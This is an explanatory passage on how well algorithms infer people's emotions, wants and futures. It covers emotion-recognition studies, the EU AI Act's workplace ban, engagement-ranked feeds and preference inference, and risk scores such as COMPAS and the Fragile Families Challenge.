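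The researchers used two sets of recordings. MuSE contains unscripted monologues of about two minutes, and the speakers rated their own feelings immediately after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and some of the actors rated themselves later, while watching the recordings. The ratings covered valence (how negative or positive a feeling is) and activation (how calm or excited the person is). The researchers measured agreement between two sets of ratings with a coefficient that is 1 when they are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

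| Recordings and rating | Observers vs self-report | Best model vs self-report | Best model vs observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE, activation | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| MuSE, valence | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.64 |
| IEMOCAP, activation | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| IEMOCAP, valence | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

For MuSE, the first two columns compare ratings of whole monologues, and the last compares ratings of short segments. The observers in the first column provide a human baseline.

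In MuSE's activation results, the model that worked from sound agreed fairly well with observers about how excited a speaker seemed (0.48), but barely at all with the speakers' own ratings (0.03). It had learned to match the observers' judgments, which were also poor guides to how excited the speakers said they were. On valence, the best model did about as well as the observers, but neither did very well. The observers' poor performance fits Ickes's finding that strangers miss most of what a person is thinking.

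Observers did much better on IEMOCAP and clearly beat the models on valence. El-Tawil and colleagues think the agreement was closer probably because the actors rated themselves later. An actor who watches his own performance sees roughly what an observer sees, so his rating may partly describe how he looked.

OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20B agreed more with the speaker on valence when it read a whole MuSE monologue (0.34) than when it read one short segment at a time (0.26). The subject of the passage made a far larger difference. The researchers had the same model estimate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how personally significant each passage was to the speaker. Its agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the MuSE passages it rated most significant and was near zero for those it rated least significant.

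That result is impressive but needs checking, because one model both sorted the passages and made the predictions, and the researchers reviewed only a tenth of the sorting by hand. People talking about something that matters to them may also say how they feel. Software analysing the speech of a call-centre worker reading out a refund policy would have the least informative kind of speech to work with, because she isn't saying how she feels.

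Studies of typed conversation have also found a gap between what people feel and what they appear to feel. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside annotators labelled the emotions in customer-service chats, and their agreement with the customers' own reports was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 200 conversations in which people had noted changes in their own emotions. The models had to name the emotions from a list of 20. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly named emotions, ten models scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored 0.11. Some of the labels are close in meaning, such as "jittery" and "nervous", but partial credit for near misses raised the scores only to between 0.23 and 0.28.

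None of these studies compares what a model infers from faces with what people report feeling, so they can't show how much a camera would add. They do suggest that a model can be good at recognising how someone comes across but poor at inferring how that person feels.

### The EU ban at work and in education

The EU's AI Act has banned emotion inference in workplaces and places of education since 2 February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* quotes Article 5(1)(f), which prohibits selling, deploying or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in these settings, except for systems intended "for medical or safety reasons".

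The Act gives its reasons in introductory paragraphs called recitals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, Recital 44 questions the scientific basis of these systems and lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings, in almost the same words, for research on facial expressions. The recital also calls the systems intrusive and refers to the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students.

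Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explained how to apply it, interpreting "workplace" broadly. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* notes that the ban covers recruitment and probation, and applies to emotions inferred from the way someone types as well as from faces and voices. Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* lists some of the Commission's examples, including analysing the voices of call-centre staff, scoring the emotional tone of video meetings and using cameras to track how satisfied shop workers are.

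The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. It doesn't apply to software that looks for resentment in the wording of employees' emails, although data protection law may still restrict that. A shop may analyse its customers' emotions if it isn't tracking its staff, but the Act classifies that use as high-risk. Software may also detect a smile, provided that nobody uses it to infer an emotion.

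The Act doesn't count pain and fatigue as emotions, so a system that detects a drowsy driver is allowed. The Commission reads the two exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers therapeutic uses but not general monitoring for stress or burnout, and the safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud.

There has been little visible enforcement so far. In May 2026, Digital Magazin's *Emotionserkennung verboten* reported that start-ups were still selling prohibited tools, despite possible fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and that national authorities had yet to bring their first cases. The best precedent is a 2022 decision, made before the Act, in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the EU's general data protection rules by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded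 calls. The authority fined the bank and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

### Inaccuracy or intrusion

Accurate software would resolve the recital's scientific objection but not its objection to intrusiveness. If a headset could detect, 99 times out of 100, that a call-centre worker was furious while she remained polite to the customer, the scientific doubts would be gone, but her employer would know something that she had kept to herself and that hadn't affected her work. In this respect, an accurate headset would be more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

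The scope of the ban suggests that it has more to do with power and intrusion than with accuracy. An emotion camera is no more accurate on customers than on staff, yet the Act bans only its use on staff. Concern about accuracy explains part of the scope, because mistakes do more harm to people who depend on whoever is watching them. But it doesn't explain why the ban leaves out written text. Neither does concern about intrusion, since an employer who learns from a worker's emails that she is furious has intruded about as much as one who learns it from her voice.

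In *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque*, Bouchagiar argues for an unconditional ban on police use of AI to infer emotions, solely because it is intrusive. The European Parliament had proposed a ban, but the final AI Act only classifies the practice as high-risk. Bouchagiar also wants a human right to "opacity", which would protect people's pre-conscious and unconscious emotional states from the government whatever the technology can do.

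Many people argue that AI shouldn't make decisions about people because it can't reach the subconscious, whereas Bouchagiar worries that it will. There is little evidence that AI does so now, and comparing its inferences with self-reports couldn't provide any, as with digital twins. But his argument is about what a government should be allowed to know, so it doesn't depend on what current systems can detect.

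Anyone who justifies the ban as a protection against intrusion still has to explain why a perceptive supervisor is allowed to notice that the worker is furious, but headset software is not allowed to detect it. The most likely answer is that the supervisor hears an occasional call and soon forgets most of it, while the software could score every call and keep the scores for the next promotion decision. The same objection would apply to a supervisor who kept such records by hand.

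## Social media feeds that infer wants from clicks

Bouchagiar fears that software will one day reach people's unconscious states. Many others believe that it already does, and that algorithms therefore know us better than we know ourselves. This view is roughly the opposite of the popular objection. Its usual example is the social media feed, which selects posts by predicting how each user will react. Feeds are good at holding attention, but this doesn't show that they have identified what anyone wants.

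### "Better than I know myself"

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known defender of the claim. World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020) quotes him telling an audience at Davos that, with enough data, computing power and biological knowledge, "you can reach a point where you know me better than I know myself". iDNES.cz's *Do Prahy dorazil slavný intelektuál Harari. Předpovídá budoucnost s AI* reports that he repeated the claim in a lecture in Prague, saying that AI understands our emotions and weaknesses better than we do and can therefore manipulate us.

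Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who campaigns against manipulative technology, made a similar argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). He said a magician can fool people because the magician knows something about the limits of their minds that they don't. Others make the claim as a boast. Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicting that Google would know you better than your partner does, and perhaps better than you do. Knafo's slogan about algorithms as the new unconscious is a similar claim.

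The study that used Facebook Likes to predict personality gives the claim little support, because it mostly compared the computer's predictions with people's own descriptions of themselves. Harari's main example is hypothetical. He realised at 21 that he was gay, and suggests that software tracking his eyes on a beach could have detected this when he was 14.

Liran Razinsky, who teaches at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, has two objections. The first is that self-knowledge differs in kind from classification. When Harari came to see himself as gay, perhaps after years of resistance, the realisation became part of who he was. Software that labelled him gay seven years earlier would not have had the same knowledge. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the danger Harari has in mind. A government that persecutes gay people could act on a correct label without knowing what being gay means to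 a 14-year-old.

Razinsky's second objection is that our failures to know ourselves are part of who we are. A narcissist, for example, can't see his own narcissism, because its purpose is to keep him from feeling worthless. Razinsky concludes that a complete and undistorted record of his life would misrepresent him, because it would leave out the distortion. This is less convincing, because the narcissist's distortions affect what he says and does, so a sufficiently detailed record could include them. Razinsky himself describes someone whose friends know all about his rages, though he hardly admits to having a temper. If the friends have also noticed that he denies it, they seem to know this part of him better than he does.

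The software in Harari's example would observe where a boy looks and would have to infer what he desires. A boy might stare at a man because he is attracted to him or envies his build. In the terms used earlier, the gaze is a proxy for the construct, desire. A feed has the same difficulty inferring what a user wants from each click.

### How a feed ranks posts

A ranking system starts with a pool of posts a user could see. For each post, it estimates how likely the user is to react in various ways and combines these estimates into a score. It then shows the highest-scoring posts first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter (now X) used ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or linger on it for at least two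 minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

Twitter published its formula that spring:

score = sum of (weight of each reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

A like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply had a weight of 13.5. Suppose the friend who cancels dinners opens the app and the system has two posts to rank, with invented probabilities for how she will respond. She has a 40 per cent chance of liking her sister's photograph of a garden and no chance of replying to it. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking a stranger's post mocking unemployed people and a 4 per cent chance of replying to it. The photograph scores 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The stranger's post scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.55, so it appears first, even though she would reply only because it had made her furious.

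The formula took some account of displeasure. Two of the ten predictions were that the user would report a post or signal that they wanted less like it. Both had large negative weights, but most people who dislike a post don't take either step.

Ranking by engagement relies on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. The assumption works well enough for a lot of shopping, but badly wherever people regularly do things they would rather not do.

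### A user who can't stop scrolling

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, even though she is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be right.

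Their mathematical model gives each user two sides. The impulsive side reacts only to the current post, and if the post appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the considered side, which thinks ahead, decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered side's preferences as what the user really wants. The model has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the considered side while the user is still interested.
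- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes to read a post.
- *q* is the probability, after each post, that she is still interested.
- *p* is the probability that a post pulls her on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, a visit then works out as follows:

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

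The first part of each formula covers the posts she reads while she still wants to be there. The second part covers the posts she reads after she has had enough, which have no value to her and take up her time.

Suppose that for the friend, v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8. She wants to read five posts, and they give her a net benefit of 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. The platform now tries out posts that are harder and harder to stop reading:

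| Chance that a post pulls her on (p) | Posts read | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would read 24 posts per visit and end up 9 points worse off than if she had stayed away. In the model she can foresee this, so she stops using the platform. The platform's staff see her visits get steadily longer until she deletes her account without warning.

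They couldn't have spotted the problem from the length of her visits. If she reads ten posts, she may have found them interesting enough to keep reading (q = 0.9 and p = 0), for a net benefit of 20. Or she may have wanted only five and read another five because she failed to stop, for a net benefit of 5.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform is trying to make its users happy and has no interest in advertising revenue. Their model shows that good intentions wouldn't be enough to achieve this. Some compelling posts may still be good for people, such as a gripping series of science videos that satisfies both sides of the user. Whether longer visits are good or bad for users depends on what the platform shows them.

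There is good evidence that many people behave as the model describes. In a randomised experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), smartphone users who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less than those who could not. People without self-control problems would have had little use for the limits. The economists estimated that such problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. They also found that people are partly unaware of these problems, so the last row of the table looks optimistic. A user who underestimates how long she will stay may keep coming back even though each visit leaves her worse off.

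Platforms could learn more about what users want by asking them. If users report being less satisfied just after a long visit than others do after a short one, the content probably keeps people on the platform without giving them what they want. Many platforms run surveys, but these produce far less data than clicks do.

### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody could read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order. For each post, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they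 wanted to see posts like it.

The table gives some of the differences between the ranked posts and the newest ones, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants reported | Ranked posts compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Author's anger | +0.47 |
| Author's hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
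| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants posts like this (all posts) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants posts like this (political posts) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, so it successfully predicted what would hold their attention. But people said they wanted the posts it chose only very slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political posts less.

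Harari has said that trial and error by feeds had shown that fear, anger, hatred and greed hold people's attention best, according to Главком's *ШІ уже навчився «зламувати» людей*, a Ukrainian report of his conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein. The audit supports him on anger, which was by far the most amplified emotion in political posts. However, the ranked posts also made readers slightly happier, and the researchers didn't measure greed.

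Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so posts by what that person had said they wanted. The top ten contained less anger and less partisan material than under Twitter's ranking. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing posts by the other political side, while hostile posts about the other side remained about as common. So the considered preferences that a feed neglects aren't necessarily admirable. They may not be accurate either, since someone may say he doesn't want angry posts because he thinks he shouldn't want them.

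The audit covers only one moment in 2023, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also can't show whether feeds change people, which is what worries Harari and Harris most. Field experiments on that question have had mixed results. As Milli and colleagues note, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) found that Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms had no significant effect on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 users of X install an extension that moved hostile political posts up or down their feeds. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Both teams measured political feelings, so neither result shows how well a feed matches what its users want. But if feeds can "hack" people, as Harari puts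 it, their effect on these feelings seems small, at least within a few months.

### Why more data would not be enough

Even if Twitter's system failed because it had too little data, no amount of data about behaviour would have been enough by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. An observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation has perfect predictive understanding, but still cannot work out what the person wants from that alone.

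The proof uses three terms. A policy states what someone does in each situation. A reward function states what they want, by giving every available action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including the person's biases and lapses. Together they satisfy

planner(reward) = policy

The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both things on the left. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

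Take a man who eats sweets every night from a bowl that his flatmate keeps filled. On Saturdays he walks past the sweets in the supermarket without buying any. Most people would guess that he is trying to cut down and that his willpower fails in the evenings. But at least four accounts fit his behaviour exactly:

| Account | Reward at night | Reward in the shop | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves sweets, dislikes buying them | eat 1, leave 0 | walk past 1, buy 0 | Picks the highest reward |
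| Weak-willed dieter | eat 0, leave 1 | walk past 1, buy 0 | Picks the highest reward, except when sweets are within reach |
| Acts against every preference | eat −1, leave 0 | walk past −1, buy 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | all 0 | all 0 | Follows habit, whatever the rewards |

Suppose a household robot is designed to help a man. If he loves sweets, it should keep his sweet bowl full, and if he is dieting, it should hide the bowl. The robot can't work out which to do just by watching him for longer. If he gives a bag of sweets to a neighbour, he may be dieting, or he may love sweets and be generous. Whatever he does, one can construct a reward function that gives a 1 to his actions and a 0 to everything else. According to that function, he always gets exactly what he wants.

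The robot has no guaranteed safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that whatever the robot does, some possible set of preferences makes the outcome at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every account has to contain enough information to generate the man's behaviour, so no program can be much shorter than one that only generates that behaviour. The account in which he gets exactly what he wants needs only two more lines, one that awards a point for whatever he does and one that picks the action with the most points. The account in which he acts against every preference needs the same lines with the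 signs reversed.

A realistic account of the dieter has to specify when his willpower fails and how badly, which may depend on his day at the office and on whether the sweets are chocolate. He looks simple in the table only because it covers just two situations. The simplest accounts are therefore likely to be wrong. Even the correct account has a counterpart of almost the same length that predicts the same behaviour, in which every preference is reversed and the planner acts against each one.

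Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are about as simple as any account can be, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic account is longer. Their main reason is that it has to settle many questions about what counts as a mistake, which different cultures, and even the same person at different times, answer differently.

### Assumptions that help

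Nobody seriously believes that the man acts against all his preferences. We reject that idea because of what we already believe about people, and the proof shows that we can't have learned all of it by watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. Their result applies to human observers as much as to machines. In practice, though, people who judge each other's motives share many of these assumptions, while a system that learns only from clicks relies on whatever assumptions its designers built in. For an engagement-ranked feed, the main assumption is that people want what they react to.

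Asking the man is the obvious way to improve on that. If he says he wishes he ate fewer sweets, most of us would stop believing that he is simply enjoying himself. But his answer is also behaviour, and a man who always acted against his preferences might give it because he preferred to say the opposite. It counts as evidence only if we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. That is a modest assumption, and the study by Morris and colleagues suggests that people know a fair amount about what they care about when they choose.

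Knowledge of human psychology also helps a program infer what people want. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2015) wrote programs that estimate a person's preferences together with how much the person overvalues immediate rewards. In one of their examples, someone takes a longer route to a vegetarian café to avoid passing a doughnut shop. A program that assumes perfect self-control has trouble explaining the detour, but one that allows for temptation can infer that the person would rather not eat doughnuts and doesn't trust himself near them.

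How someone reaches a decision is a third kind of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out which, if we knew what its variables stood for. Brain scans might one day give similar evidence about people, but researchers would first have to work out which brain activity represents money and which represents Bob.

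Language models have an advantage over feeds here. Their training data contain many accounts of failed diets and regretted evenings online, so a model would probably suggest, without being programmed to, that the man is a weak-willed dieter. It might still be wrong, as he may have given up dieting years ago and just dislike supermarket sweets.

Feeds come close to reversing the popular claim that a machine can deal with what people say openly but can't reach what moves them without their noticing. A feed registers that the friend pauses over photographs of the other couple's parties, a habit she may never have noticed, and it can predict that she will pause again. It is likely to miss her considered wish to see fewer of these photographs, which she could state if asked. Even so, the feed has only recorded a pause. It has not found the repressed envy that a psychoanalyst might look for, and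 she might be pausing because she misses the couple.

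## Risk scores and forecasts of people's lives

Courts, hospitals and employers also act on predictions about people, and mistakes in these predictions do more harm than showing someone unwanted posts. Some judges see a score that estimates how likely police are to arrest a defendant again, and American health systems have used scores to choose patients for extra care. A program can calculate such a score without understanding anyone's reasons for acting. If decisions based on scores turn out better than decisions by people who have met the defendant or patient, good decisions about people don't always require understanding them.

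### Formulas and experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting behaviour. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule based on past cases combines the same facts. Meehl restricted the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole.

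*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave men who came before the Illinois parole board one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When two prison psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep his parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time. When they predicted that he would break it, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time. Predictions based on Burgess's points were right 86 and 51 per cent of the time. His method also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

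Meehl's book covered between 16 and 20 studies comparing formulas with experts. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. The standard meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 63 studies, experts were substantially more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52 per cent of them and experts did better in 10 per cent.

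Experts did relatively worse in Grove's analysis when the information included a clinical interview. This seems to count against the idea that meeting people makes it easier to forecast what they will do. But somebody still had to conduct the interviews and record what mattered, so the result is more about how people combine information than how they gather it.

Recht argues that the method of scoring almost guarantees the formula's success. One common method gives each prediction a penalty:

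penalty = (p − y)²

The penalty for each forecast is (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that a man will keep his parole, and y is 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. Suppose ten men have identical files and seven of them will keep their parole. Giving each man a 70 per cent chance produces the lowest average penalty, 0.21. Giving them all 50 or 90 per cent raises it to 0.25. An expert who has only the files can't tell the men apart, so she can match a forecast based on the past rate for such men but not beat it. In practice experts often do worse, partly because they are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg built formulas that imitated individual clinicians, and most were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

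People do care more about their own case than about the average, as Recht objects. But a defendant who can't know in advance whether a judge will be wrong about her still has reason to prefer the method that makes fewer mistakes. Recht's other cautions are harder to rebut. Statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes, and many decisions don't reduce to a short list of answers.

### The broken leg

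Meehl also described a case in which the expert should ignore the formula. A table based on past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this week he has broken his leg. Most facts like this come up too rarely to be included in a table, but an expert who knows the person's circumstances can notice them.

Meehl accepted this but wanted to check how often experts are right when they say that a case is different. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) later checked this at 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Employees hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired people who left sooner.

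Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

There is also evidence that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The workers had the caller's account and the family's records, which could show that a score made no sense. A judge who overrules an algorithm may have only an impression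 of the defendant. People therefore seem to overrule algorithms well when they know something specific that the formula leaves out, but badly when they just feel that this person is different.

### COMPAS and the people it scores

COMPAS is a commercial program that courts across the United States use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It combines answers to a questionnaire with the person's criminal record and gives a score from 1 to 10. The judge decides on bail or a sentence, and may see the score along with the rest of the file.

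Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with 400 people, recruited online, who had no training in criminal justice. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from the records of 1,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendants' sex, age and criminal history, but not their race. Dressel and Farid scored the predictions against arrest records. They also tested a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

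| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Typical participant | 62.8% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67.0% |
| COMPAS | 65.2% |
| Formula with two facts | 66.8% |

The questionnaire behind COMPAS covers 137 items, so the success of predictions based on only two facts was embarrassing for its maker. The company answered that the risk score uses only six items, and that most of the items assess what help a defendant needs. Even so, courts were paying for predictions that anyone could have made by hand.

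In the original experiment, participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and found that people did worse without this feedback. When asked about violent crime, they predicted it far too often and were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for COMPAS. Only about one defendant in nine was arrested for a violent crime, so a prediction that nobody would be arrested for one would also have been right about 89 per cent of the time.

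COMPAS's errors also differ by race. In Dressel and Farid's sample, it wrongly predicted reoffending for 40 per cent of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 25 per cent of the white ones. The participants' majority votes made the same error for 37 and 27 per cent, although the participants were not told the defendants' race.

Part of this gap follows from arithmetic. Suppose that 60 per cent of people labelled "high risk" and 20 per cent of those labelled "low risk" will be arrested again, whichever of two groups they belong to. The first group has 75 high-risk and 25 low-risk members, so 50 will be arrested and 50 won't. Of the 50 who won't, 30 (60 per cent) have the high-risk label. The second group has 25 high-risk and 75 low-risk members, so 70 won't be arrested, and 10 of these (14 per cent) have the high-risk label. As long as the groups' arrest rates differ and the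 predictions are imperfect, no software can keep the labels' meaning the same for both groups and also make these error rates equal.

Arrest rates may mislead because an arrest is a proxy for a crime. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and a program trained on arrests will rate them as more dangerous than they are.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

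COMPAS might predict poorly because it has too little information about each defendant. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes with much more information. They used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. By the time the children were nine, the study had collected 12,942 variables, from family income to teachers' reports. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes measured when the children were 15.

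Salganik and colleagues scored predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 0 means the predictions were no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means they were perfect. The best scores were 0.19 for the child's school grades and slightly over 0.2 for the family's material hardship. They were only around 0.05 for eviction, a parent's job loss, a parent's job training and the child's perseverance. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

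As with digital twins, plain accuracy would have made the results look better. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy* reports that 6 per cent of the families in the training data had been evicted, so predicting no evictions would have been right for about 94 per cent of them.

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades had been much better or worse than the best model predicted. They divide prediction error into two parts:

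expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error arises because children with identical recorded data still turn out differently. Learning error arises because the model misestimates the average outcome for such children.

Charles's case shows how irreducible error arises. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term when the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted an average of 3.15 on a four-point scale using data from before he was nine, which could not have included his move to the basement. He got 1.75. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

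In other cases the information existed but the survey missed it. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. Lola's grades averaged 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In her interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. In the model's data, her answer was identical to that of every other child who had ticked that box. The model predicted an average of 2.71, but hers was 1.25.

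Adding questions about neighbours and basements can reduce irreducible error while increasing learning error, because each new question makes it harder to find enough similar children to learn from. Even if all 12,942 variables had only two possible answers, there would be far more combinations of answers than people who have ever lived.

The interviews made sense of each of these children's grades, so the researchers gained some interpretive understanding, but they didn't gain a better forecasting method. Knowing why Charles did badly doesn't help anyone predict which other child will move to a basement. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

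### Language models and records of whole lives

The Fragile Families Challenge predates modern language models and had only a few thousand families. The most demanding test since then used data on the entire population of the Netherlands. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023.

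Some teams used government registers covering nearly six million people aged 18 to 45, with details of their work, income, housing and relatives. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes a method for turning these records into text that a language model can process. Its developers generated over 100 million "books of life", each about three pages long, for four million people. Another team adapted life2vec, a model that processes the events of a life as a sequence, much as a language model processes words.

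Teams in the other part of the contest used a survey that asked people about topics such as their health, values, relationships and plans. Only 1,382 respondents had known outcomes, so these teams had far fewer people to learn from.

Sivak and colleagues scored each method by its F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

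Precision is the share of people predicted to have a child who did have one. Recall is the share of people who had a child whom the method identified.

| Method | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic demographic facts | Registers | 0.19 |
| Language model | Registers | 0.57 |
| Adapted life2vec | Registers | 0.57 |
| Best model | Registers | 0.59 |
| Basic demographic facts | Survey | 0.25 |
| Stated plans to have children | Survey | 0.64 |
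| Best model | Survey | 0.76 |

The winners in both parts used decision trees, an older technique that combines many yes-or-no rules. The best register model flagged 64 per cent of the people who had a child, but 45 per cent of those it flagged did not have one.

The survey's lead is smaller than it looks in the table, because a larger share of its respondents had children, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. When Sivak and colleagues made the shares equal, the best survey score fell to 0.63. But when they ran both winning models on the same people, the register model's predictions still had larger errors. Asking people about their plans evidently helped a great deal. Most of the survey models did no better than a formula that used only the answer to that question, and performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the answer from two of the models.

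Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Two couples who are equally healthy and equally keen to have a child may conceive in different months, and one may lose the pregnancy. Sivak and colleagues simulated this and estimated that even a model given every relevant fact about people's situations and plans would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task. The best model scored well below that, so better data or methods could still help. Adding more people to the data probably wouldn't, since the register model improved very little beyond 100,000 cases.

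The contest took place in 2024, and newer language models may do better. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans. When it had to predict both what would happen next and when, it did three times as well as the best older method they tried. Most of its predictions could still have been wrong, because the older methods may have done very badly.

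Language models can also find useful information in what people write. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used childhood essays by Britons born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. Such a model could be useful for research on groups, but its makers warn that the results may not hold for children at school today, and that predicting the outcomes doesn't explain what in the essays is connected with them.

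### Predicting costs to find the sick

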